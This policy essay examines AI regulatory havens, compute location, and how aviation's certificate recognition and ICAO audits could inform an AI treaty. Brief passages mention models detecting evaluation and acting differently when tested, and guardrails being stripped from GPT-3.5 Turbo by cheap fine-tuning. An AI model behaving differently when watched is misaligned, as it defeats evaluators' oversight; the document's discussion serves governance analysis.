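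Leicht would rather see allied democracies attract a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business. He suggests they offer government contracts, investment from pension funds, quick permits for data centres, competitive corporate tax rates, and exemptions that let developers train on data at least as freely as in America. He wants to make the Western supply of AI less dependent on one government, and he does not propose weaker safety rules. But several of these terms resemble what open ship registries offer, and a government that has just competed for a developer's data centre may be reluctant to inspect it strictly.

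Leicht had warned that a loud public offer would force Anthropic to refuse it. Austria made such an offer in late June, while the models were still offline. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Henna Virkkunen proposing that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic", according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain how the move would work. The consultant Dan Toma objected that moving a company "does not necessarily move its dependencies" (Toma, 2026, *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*). A European Anthropic would still need American cloud providers and American-designed chips.

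Austria invited Anthropic to a place where the EU AI Act applies, with the predictability of European law as its selling point, so it was not offering a haven in the sense used here. The offer is evidence against the assumption that developers always prefer the place with the fewest rules, though nobody knows whether it appealed to Anthropic.

### Training runs in foreign data centres

A developer can keep its headquarters at home and train its models elsewhere. Google did something similar with books, scanning them in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected it, and then showing snippets to readers in Europe. Lancieri and his co-authors see the same opportunity in AI. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. Developers therefore have a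 reason to train outside the EU and sell to Europeans. A safety treaty would have the same gap if its duties applied only where training takes place.

Training needs chips, electricity and buildings, which are easier to find than a piece of software. For that reason, governments have become interested in regulating AI through the states that host the chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines this approach. Companies that run data centres can also help by checking who their customers are, recording how much compute they use and cutting off those who break the rules.

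Redwood says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, although it found no good figures for where each developer's compute is. The largest plans elsewhere are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI and its partners said they would build one gigawatt of it. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed company, Humain, with similar ambitions. These projects depend on American chips, which need US export licences. A Gulf government that ignored American conditions would therefore risk its future supply, but it would still have the chips already installed.

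Saudi Arabia has also considered giving foreign operators a special legal status. In April 2025, its communications regulator consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let some data centres on Saudi soil operate under another state's law. The draft mainly concerns who has authority over data, but it would separate a data centre's location from the law that governs it, as a flag does for a ship. Whether that created a haven would depend on which state's law the operator could choose and whether that state carried out inspections.

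Some Chinese companies have already moved AI training abroad for a reason unrelated to safety rules. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that companies including Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that they could not buy at home. This shows that large developers can train models abroad when they have enough reason to. The host countries did not need to have a frontier developer of their own or pass an unusual law.

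Treaty designers have paid little attention to non-parties' access to cloud computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for controlling AI hardware. Only one would restrict that access, and only two would require compute providers to verify their customers' identities.

### Serving users over the internet

People can use an AI model hosted in another country without a customs check. Online casinos have long taken bets from people in countries that ban them. Governments can block the websites, but doing so effectively is hard. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, warns that AI companies could operate from permissive states and reach stricter ones through intermediaries.

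Frontier developers have more to lose than a casino, because they want contracts with banks, hospitals and governments. These customers have legal departments and pay invoices, so their home states can threaten the developer's revenue. The EU AI Act relies on this to reach foreign providers. When Apple and Meta disliked Europe's rules, they held back some AI models from the European market rather than try to supply them covertly.

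The developer's home government can act even faster, as the June order showed. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality on a shared cloud service, so an order about foreigners became a much wider shutdown. Selling access is probably the easiest of these activities to control, since either the home state or the customer's state can interrupt it.

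### Open weights and internal use

Publishing a model's weights is very hard to undo. Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate. Only the government with jurisdiction over the developer has a good chance of preventing publication. Afterwards, other states can prohibit companies from using the model and ask websites to remove it, but they can't recall the copies.

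A country could become a haven for open weights without attracting developers from abroad, just by letting a domestic developer publish a dangerous model. Some large models still need expensive hardware to run, so control over compute would slow their spread for a while. But that would offer little protection in the pathogen case, where one user with enough hardware could cause the harm.

Internal deployment is hard for foreign governments to police because the developer may never release the model. A developer might use it to write code, design chips or train its successor, and earn money only from the results. Foreign governments would have no sale to block and perhaps no product to test. The state hosting the developer could send inspectors, and a cloud provider might notice unusual activity. There is no public evidence of a developer moving internal use abroad to avoid regulation, but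 outsiders would probably not know if one had. California's reporting duty for internal use would be hard to copy in a treaty unless every host state could check the reports.

### The regulatory game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game between states and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate an activity on its own territory. If it does, a company can comply, leave the market or evade the rule, which means moving the activity to a laxer country while still hoping to supply customers in the original one. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its law abroad. For instance, after a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies store anywhere.

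In a game with several governments, the company can share its savings with the state that takes it in. The paper gives Ireland as an example. Technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports, and the government had reason to keep taxes and regulation light while other EU countries bore much of the cost. The game can end in separate national rules with some tolerated evasion, harmonised rules, a Brussels effect, or fragmentation, where each country insists on its own rules whatever the consequences.

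For AI, they expect mostly fragmented regulation, because they think governments care too much about leading in AI to accept a common regime or let the EU set the rules. They would be more hopeful about a global agreement if governments came to see AI, like nuclear weapons, as a threat to humanity.

The EU extended the AI Act to foreign providers before any developer had tried to evade it. The Act still doesn't cover a model that is trained, used and kept abroad.

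The game also suggests which rules belong in a treaty. If companies can easily evade a national rule, states have more reason to adopt it together. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Law and AI and several partner organisations, uses this kind of evasion, known as regulatory arbitrage, as one of four tests. The other three are whether harm crosses borders, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together.

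They applied these tests to nine policy areas. International rules offered strong benefits for overseeing compute providers, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, managing risk and tracing the origin of AI-generated content. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, bias and chip distribution. The chip result may seem odd, since much of the argument about havens depends on chips. One possible reason is that so few countries control the supply that they can do a lot without a global agreement.

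### Will regulation drive AI abroad?

United Nations University's March 2026 article *The AI Governance Arbitrage* predicts that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move to countries with fewer restrictions, but it gives no data. So far, however, there has been no visible exodus of headquarters since California's frontier law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, although companies have lobbied, complained and delayed products.

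That record offers limited reassurance, because today's rules cost companies of this size little. Publishing a safety framework costs far less than building a gigawatt data centre. A treaty that made a developer stop training for a year, or never release its best model, could cost it billions. In the relocation test, moving would then save a developer many times more than it would under any rule so far. Nobody has observed how a frontier company behaves under a rule that costly.

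Companies' threats to leave can also influence legislation even if no company leaves. According to Lancieri et al., technology companies cited the innovation race to help persuade California's governor to veto a stricter AI safety bill in 2024. If Redwood is right that the US government would block a departure, legislators should give much less weight to threats to leave the country, though a threat to move from California to Texas would still be credible.

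For the next few years, the more convincing view is that havens are unlikely, because so few places have the chips and skilled people. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced AI chips. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. A small country can change its laws in a month, but it can't build its own version of this supply chain.

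However, the claim depends on who controls the bottleneck. The United States could use its control over chips to keep developers out of havens if it wanted the standard enforced. If it stayed outside the treaty, that control would instead keep its developers in a country that did not apply the standard. Lancieri and his co-authors also expect data to become a tighter constraint than chips, which would make control over chips matter less. The scale of recent data-centre construction suggests that this hasn't happened yet. Talent is a weaker barrier than chips because people can move between countries more easily than data centres can.

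### Small havens and rival powers

Some people think the real danger is a rival great power rather than small states with lax rules. A developer leaving the United States would need a host with money, electricity, chips and enough independence to resist American pressure. There are few candidates. Canada is closely tied to the American economy, the Gulf states need American chips, and the EU has stricter rules. China meets most of the conditions, but an American company would have great difficulty moving there.

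China also doesn't need to attract foreign developers to become a haven. It has its own developers, a large home market and a domestic chip industry, so being shut out of foreign markets would hurt its companies less than it would hurt a developer in a small country. The United States has the same advantages, and from the EU's perspective it could be the most tempting low-regulation destination. Lancieri and colleagues describe its January 2025 executive order, which revoked several earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move there.

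The great-power view seems right for frontier models at present. A treaty that included every small state but left out the United States or China would miss many of the developers it was meant to cover. Small states still matter for open weights and for data centres that foreign companies rent. They will matter more if dangerous models become cheaper to build.

### When less compute is enough

Researchers keep finding ways to train models with fewer operations, and newer chips perform more operations for the same money and electricity. A capability that once needed one of the world's largest data centres can later be developed in a much smaller one. A treaty aimed at a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, would have to lower its compute threshold over time to keep covering the models that pose it.

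Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a policy stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks: making monitored data centres follow the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect monitoring and chip tracking to hold up fairly well as the threshold falls, because inspectors can monitor each known chip and few factories make new ones. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder, because a small data centre looks like an ordinary building.

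The table uses their power estimates and descriptions. A chip here means the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. The costs assume $30,000 a chip, and the training times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The last column shows how long it would take to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the EU's most demanding tier.

| Chips | Cost of chips | Power | What a satellite might see | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
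|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | $300 million | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | 29 days |
| 1,000 | $30 million | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 9.5 months |
| 100 | $3 million | 0.1 MW | Possibly just a 12-metre container | 8 years |

If better methods cut the operations needed for the same capability to a tenth, the 1,000-chip site could finish training in a month. Very few governments could host a $3 billion cluster without foreign help, but many could afford a $30 million site. The number of possible hosts would therefore grow even if no country changed its laws.

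Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection starts to fail below around 10,000 chips, assuming nobody is hiding them. In one set of tests, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if operators actively conceal them. They also cite Epoch AI figures showing that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have traceable owners too, but roughly a million might not.

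A haven would make detection harder still, because its government can close its airspace and withhold electricity records. Aircraft can detect more than satellites, and electricity records can reveal a building that draws constant power. Without either, treaty members would rely mainly on satellites, informants and intelligence agencies. The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study, and agencies with better equipment may be able to find smaller sites.

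Finding a data centre does not give anyone the right to enter it. A host state outside the treaty could admit that it has the data centre and still refuse an inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detection but leave open how states should respond.

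## Recognising another state's safety certificates

States that join a treaty and let inspectors in must still decide whose inspections to accept. A developer that has passed an inspection at home will want to sell in dozens of other countries, and each of them can either rely on the home regulator's certificate or repeat the inspection. Mutual recognition means that one state accepts another's certificate without inspecting again. Airlines have depended on it since the 1940s, because they could not keep to international timetables if their aircraft needed a full inspection at every stop.

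### From the design office to the runway

Suppose a Kenyan airline buys a new Boeing 787 to fly from Nairobi to Amsterdam. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has already examined the design and issued a type certificate, which covers every aircraft Boeing builds to that design. Kenya's regulator registers the airline's 787 and issues a certificate of airworthiness, which confirms that this aircraft matches an approved design and is fit to fly. The regulator also examines the airline's maintenance, training and management before issuing an air operator certificate. The pilots need licences that Kenya, as the state of registry, has issued or validated.

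The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must then authorise the airline before it can land commercially in the EU. According to EASA's *Third Country Operators*, the airline submits its operator certificate with the detailed permissions attached and answers a technical questionnaire. EASA has 30 days to assess a complete file, but can take several months if it calls a meeting or audits the airline on site. An authorised airline can add a second 787 without prior approval, but needs EASA's approval before adding a type new to its fleet. The Dutch government separately grants the commercial right to fly the route.

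EASA tests the airline against ICAO's standards, not against the EU's rules for its own airlines. For reasons of equal treatment, it waives any ICAO standard from which one of its member states has filed a difference. The authorisation can never cover more than the airline's home certificate from Kenya does. Private industry audits may improve the airline's risk rating, but they don't replace EASA's assessment.

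### What states promised in Chicago

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires members to accept each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the state of registry issued or validated them under requirements "equal to or above the minimum standards" set through ICAO. A state can't turn an aircraft away just because its own rules are stricter.

An American court has enforced Article 33 against the FAA. In 1979 a DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed. The FAA grounded the type and barred foreign-registered DC-10s from American airspace. European authorities soon cleared theirs after their own inspections, but the FAA kept its ban for about three more weeks. British Caledonian and other airlines sued, and in 1981 a federal appeals court held that the FAA had breached the article because it had not found that the foreign states' requirements fell below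 the ICAO minimum.

Article 33's test for recognition covers only the requirements under which a state issued a certificate, and a state can have excellent requirements but hardly any competent inspectors. ICAO's audits of governments, which came much later, address that weakness. Article 33 also omits type certificates, so no state has to recognise another's approval of a design.

Article 32 of the Chicago Convention lets a state refuse to recognise licences that its own nationals obtained abroad, for flights over its territory. The state can therefore stop a pilot who fails the medical at home from flying there on a licence from a country with easier requirements. An AI treaty could give states a similar right over domestic developers that have their models certified abroad and sell them mainly at home.

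Under Article 37, ICAO adopts the common standards, which it publishes as annexes to the Convention. Its Council, made up of elected member states, can change an annex by a two-thirds vote. Under Article 90, the change takes effect within three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all members (97 of 193) register disapproval. An amendment to the Convention itself needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by at least two-thirds of the members, and it binds only those that ratify. None of the amendments listed as in force in the 2006 edition of ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* altered Articles 33, 37, 38 or 90. An AI treaty would need the quicker annex procedure even more than the aviation treaty does, because a compute threshold can go out of date in a year or two.

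A state that can't or won't follow a standard may opt out. Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO of the difference immediately, or within 60 days for an amendment to a standard, and ICAO tells the other members. Opting out can limit where a state's aircraft may fly. If an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard at certification, Article 39 requires its certificate to list the shortfalls. Article 40 then bars it from international flights unless each state it enters gives permission. These rules rely on states reporting their own differences honestly.

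### Why states still sign bilateral agreements

Article 33 lets the Kenyan 787 fly to Amsterdam, but it doesn't help Boeing sell one to the Dutch airline KLM. KLM's aircraft go on the Dutch register, and their certificates of airworthiness must be based on a design approval that EASA accepts. EASA therefore validates the FAA's type certificate by issuing its own, based on the FAA's work and whatever else EASA chooses to examine.

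How much the importing authority examines depends largely on a bilateral agreement. EASA (2026) says its certification directorate is responsible for validating certifications from countries that have a Bilateral Aviation Safety Agreement with the EU. Under the EU–US agreement, in force since 2011, each side accepts many parts and minor changes without further review. For a new design, the importing authority concentrates on features that are novel or have caused trouble before.

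The EU has had an aviation safety agreement with China since 2020, yet its review of a Chinese jet is taking many years. An agreement provides a procedure, but regulators also need experience of each other's work before they will skip a test.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst failure of this system in recent decades involved the Boeing 737 MAX and the FAA, the regulator that others trusted most. The FAA granted the first 737 MAX an amended type certificate on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). An amended certificate extends an existing one, so the review concentrated on what Boeing had changed. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. EASA validated the certificate within weeks and left most technical findings to the FAA.

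The FAA in turn relied on Boeing. Under a programme that Congress had mandated, manufacturers carry out part of the certification themselves, which critics called a conflict of interest, as Good Morning America reported. By the end, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the MAX, including the safety assessment of new flight-control software called MCAS. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more control over the tail than its early safety documents described, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds.

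In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading triggered its MCAS software. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way. The two accidents killed all 346 people aboard (Shepardson, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). The FAA's estimate became public only in December 2019, at a congressional hearing.

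China's regulator grounded the type on 11 March, the day after the second crash, and Indonesia followed within hours. The FAA told other regulators that day that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. On 12 March Singapore, Australia and Britain closed their airspace to it, and EASA did the same for the EU that evening. Canada acted on 13 March, a few hours before the United States. So the FAA, which had the most information about the design, was among the last to act. Article 9 probably permitted the airspace closures, because it lets a state restrict flights temporarily for public safety if it treats all foreign aircraft alike.

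The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", along with Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of transparency. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but its account of the FAA fits what other investigators found. Peter DeFazio, the chairman, said that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", which is a problem for Article 33 because it makes compliance the test for recognising a certificate.

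EASA reviewed the MAX's flight-control system itself rather than relying on the FAA's assessment of the repair. It examined parts that Boeing had not changed and sent its own pilots to fly the aircraft. The FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020, and EASA's review delayed its return to European service by ten weeks, to 27 January 2021. EASA accepted Boeing's software, but it let pilots silence a stall warning that could distract them and temporarily barred certain high-precision approaches. Chinese airlines waited until January 2023, long enough that trade relations may have played a part.

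### China's C919

The C919, a single-aisle jet from the state-owned manufacturer COMAC, has carried passengers in China since 2023. European regulators considered it "too new" to approve by 2026, Lim reported in *China’s homegrown 737 competitor has to wait a while* (2024). In April 2025, EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, expected certification within three to six years, according to Business Recorder. AvioRadar's *EASA certification for China’s C919 still 3-6 years away* gives the range as 2028 to 2031.

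EASA's pilots have been flying the C919 in Shanghai, including through deliberate stalls and spins. Citing two unnamed sources, Chen reported in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (2026) that the pilots had found no major hardware problems by July 2026. Flight testing is part of the third of four steps, and the sources warned that certification was not imminent. EASA had still not finished the process in late November.

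The C919 can already fly abroad without European approval. It made its first international flight in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Can China’s C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026), and Air China now flies it daily from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar. Those aircraft are registered in China, so Article 33 applies to them. But no foreign airline has introduced the C919, and one that wanted to register it at home would need its own regulator to accept the design.

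China has sought that acceptance one country at a time for a smaller jet, the C909. *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) describes how Indonesia required evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights, while Laos issued its own acceptance certificate. On 9 November 2026, Thailand signed a memorandum on accepting Chinese-approved products.

Trade pressure may have entered the European review too. Early in 2026, Airbus could not deliver about 20 finished jets to China. *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said China had appeared to be pressing European regulators over the C919. EASA said its work was progressing with China's "full cooperation". Airbus built up about $5.82 billion of inventory that quarter, mainly because of the halt, according to The Standard's *China stalls Airbus approvals to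 pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets*. If the sources are right, a government can make it very expensive for others to withhold recognition, even when their reasons are technical. A state with a frontier AI developer and a large market could do the same.

### What should an AI certificate cover?

An AI certificate could describe a model, a developer, a data centre or a whole state, and a foreign regulator would learn something different from each.

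| Certificate for | Nearest aviation equivalent | What it would establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Type certificate | One set of weights, with stated safeguards, passed stated tests | Harm during training or internal use, before the tests |
| A developer | Air operator certificate | The company has sound procedures for testing, security and reporting incidents | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
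| A data centre | Approval of a repair station | The site's chips, customers and security are as declared | What the customers' models can do |
| A state | ICAO audit | Its laws and inspectors meet the standard | A bad decision by a good regulator |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify jurisdictions and leave firms and AI projects to national regulators. Under this jurisdictional certification, the body would assess whether a state's laws and regulators meet the standard. A major attraction is secrecy, because domestic regulators would deal with local developers. A government with a leading lab would not have to open it to an international inspectorate, which other states might try to use to obtain the lab's technology. States without inspectors could ask the international body to monitor firms for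 them.

On its own, though, a certificate for the state would have allowed the 737 MAX into service, because few people in 2017 doubted that the United States had a competent aviation regulator. A finding about the state works better as a condition for recognising narrower certificates, which is roughly how aviation uses it.

The type of narrower certificate should depend on the activity. An open-weight model needs its own certificate before publication, because no later correction will reach every copy. For internal deployment, a certificate for the developer makes more sense, since staff may use a model for months before there is a final version to test. Data centres that rent chips to foreign customers could have a site certificate, though it would be weak evidence that any particular model was safe.

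### What a foreign regulator would need to see

A pass mark from the home regulator would not be enough. For a model, the file would have to include at least:

- a digital fingerprint of the exact weights, a short code that changes if the weights do, and a description of the safeguards and tools in the tested version;
- the test methods and raw results, including how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous behaviour;
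- who ran each test, and which parts of the work the regulator delegated to the developer;
- how the developer protects the weights from theft;
- every change since the tests and every serious incident since release.

Records of delegation and late changes would have helped EASA most in 2017. They might have led it to ask who had assessed MCAS and whether the assessment described the version Boeing was about to ship.

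The file would also go out of date quickly. A type certificate has no expiry date, and a design can stay on sale for decades, so a manufacturer can accept a review of several years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier model stays on the market for 26 weeks and a thorough evaluation takes 20 people six weeks. If a second country starts its evaluation only when the model goes on sale at home, its users get the model for 20 weeks. If ten countries each run the full evaluation, they use 1,200 person-weeks on a model that is sold for only 26 weeks. There may not be enough skilled evaluators to do that for every model.

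One option is for a model's certificate to lapse when a change to the model exceeds a set size. The European Commission's guidelines use a similar threshold. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. But size is a poor guide to danger. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safety guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was also a small addition to the aircraft.

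A model can become more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing. Users find better prompts, connect it to new tools or run many copies together, and get results that the evaluators could not. A certificate would therefore need an expiry date as well as a rule about changes. Certificates could plausibly last six months for a frontier model, a year for a developer and several years for a state, but these are guesses, and nobody has the data to set the periods properly.

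### Certifying without settled tests

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can demonstrate that by flying. If failures occur independently at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n hours is about e^(−pn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs

n ≈ 3/p

hours without a failure. For one in a billion, that is three billion hours.

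Engineers get round this by calculating from parts whose failure rates they know. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. MCAS relied on one sensor, so Boeing's safety case depended heavily on its assumption about how pilots would react, and that assumption was wrong.

AI evaluators have no comparable list of parts and can't yet calculate how often a model will fail from its components, so they depend mainly on testing its behaviour. To show that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million requests, they would need about three million requests without a failure. Those requests would also have to resemble what attackers will try, and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in those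 tests weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes stated during an evaluation that it suspected it was being tested.

Two competent regulators could therefore test the same model and honestly disagree. A duty like Article 33's depends on a minimum standard that both sides can apply, and here there would be none. Trager and colleagues accept this. Their scheme starts only once states agree enough on minimum standards, and they recommend working on common evaluations first.

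In the meantime, states could recognise each other's test data but make their own safety decisions. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done this for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory follows the agreed test methods and quality rules, every member must accept its study, but each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. An AI version would need agreed methods for only a few tests at first, and could add others as they matured.

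### How much a second check is worth

Mutual recognition saves money and limits the number of places from which someone could steal a model. If ten foreign agencies held copies of the weights, there would be ten more targets. But foreign evaluators could check a model without holding a copy. EASA's pilots went to Shanghai to fly the C919, and evaluators could similarly work at a secure site under the home regulator's control, running their own tests and taking away only the results. The home government would have to admit them, which would be hard for rivals such as the United States and China to accept.

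The value of a second regulator's check would depend on how much its methods differed from the first's. If two regulators each miss a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4 percent of the time. But if 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a blind spot in a test method they share, the second check cuts the risk only to just over 15 percent. A treaty that made every state run the same tests would make certificates easier to compare, but repeating those tests would add very little.

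Another reason for outside checks is that the home regulator has its own interest in the outcome. There are few frontier developers, and governments regard them as national assets, as the US government regards Boeing. Most evidence about AI safety will be open to dispute, and a regulator may find it hard to fail its country's leading company on such evidence.

The most sensible arrangement is probably to recognise routine certificates from states with a good record, re-test a sample of models with different methods, and let any member suspend recognition at once if it sees a serious danger. The power to suspend matters most, judging by March 2019, when other regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA. Suspension would come too late once a model's weights were published, so other states have the strongest case for insisting on their own tests before an open-weight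 model is released.

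## Auditing governments instead of companies

A state that accepts foreign certificates relies on a regulator it doesn't control. For half a century after the Chicago Convention, it mostly had to trust that regulator's own assurances, because ICAO wrote aviation standards without checking whether governments applied them. A careful government could send its own inspectors abroad, as the FAA began to do in the early 1990s. But if all 193 ICAO members reviewed one another, they would need 37,056 reviews, and small regulators would spend most of their time hosting inspectors. Auditing each state once and sharing the results would take 193 audits.

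ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme examines the government authority responsible for aviation and does not audit airlines or airports directly. ICAO made these audits mandatory in 1999, after accidents had risen through the late 1980s and 1990s.

### How an aviation audit works

The state signs a memorandum of understanding with ICAO, fills in a questionnaire about its aviation industry and uploads its laws, procedures and self-assessment to an online system. ICAO uses this information to decide how many auditors to send and for how long.

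The auditors bring a standard list of protocol questions. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* covers audits from 2022 to 2024, which used 790 of them. For example, auditors might ask whether the regulator has enough inspectors for the number of airlines it supervises. Officials have to produce evidence, such as a staffing plan or inspection reports. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditors record a finding against the state, so a regulator that inspects well but keeps poor records also scores lower.

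Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements", the basic parts of a safety oversight system. The table shows world average scores in percent.

| Critical element | What auditors look for | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | A law that gives inspectors access and lets them enforce the rules | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed national rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
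| 3. State system | An authority with clear duties, money and staff | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified personnel | Minimum qualifications and regular training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before a pilot or airline starts work | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of those who already hold certificates | 58.6 | 63.1 |
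| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Follow-up and penalties when inspectors find faults | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The state's overall result is its effective implementation score:

score = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that builds no aircraft can skip the questions about aircraft design. If 700 questions apply to it and it satisfies 490, it scores 70 percent. Every question counts equally, so the state could reach 75 percent by writing 35 missing procedures or by making 35 improvements to its inspections, though the improvements would probably take much longer. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

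After the audit, the state draws up a corrective action plan. ICAO closes a finding only after verifying that the state has fixed every deficiency in it. Its staff can check a new law from headquarters but usually have to visit again to see whether inspections have improved. In 2025 ICAO identified 2,862 findings and closed 985, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026).

These return visits, called validation missions, can change a score substantially. Omobola reported in the Nigerian newspaper *Vanguard* that Nigeria's score rose from 70.23 to 91.45 percent after one in 2026. But validation missions mostly raise scores, because they focus on problems the state says it has fixed. A new full audit can also lower them. In ICAO's comparison of successive audits over ten years, 50 results improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 got worse, by an average of 15.

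The most serious result is a Significant Safety Concern, which ICAO issues when a state lets an airline or other certificate holder keep operating below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. The finding is about the regulator and does not necessarily identify a fault in a particular aircraft or airport. According to ICAO, the public can look up each country's scores online, while every member state receives the full technical details of a concern and can decide how to respond. *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (ATC News, 2026) reports that Zimbabwe resolved a concern about its air navigation services in August 2026.

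### Scores around the world

The world average reached 69 percent in 2025, ICAO announced in July 2026, up from about 62 percent in 2014. Regional results vary much more for some elements than for others. These are the 2024 averages, in percent:

| ICAO region | Legislation | Qualified personnel | Surveillance | Resolution of safety issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 67.3 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
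| Middle East | 83.7 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| South America | 78.3 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 57.1 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 74.5 | 64.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5 | 59.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6 | 61.0 | 48.5 | 35.7 |

Some of these results are old. ICAO carried out only 20 audit-programme activities in 2025 and recorded seven postponements. At that rate, it would need almost ten years to reach every member once, even if each activity were a full audit. ICAO's audit staff are considering a time limit after which results would no longer count, but ICAO has not decided on one. ICAO has never audited six states, including Somalia and Yemen, but the 187 it has audited account for 99 percent of international air traffic.

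### Do high scores mean fewer deaths?

A few studies have compared audit results with accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes an ICAO document from around 2011 that reported a correlation between implementation scores and accident rates. *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013), a master's thesis, found that states with higher compliance had lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their commercial aviation. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) also found a relationship between compliance and fatalities, using negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are usually small but occasionally very large. In the same study, fatality rates were associated with states' GDP and population.

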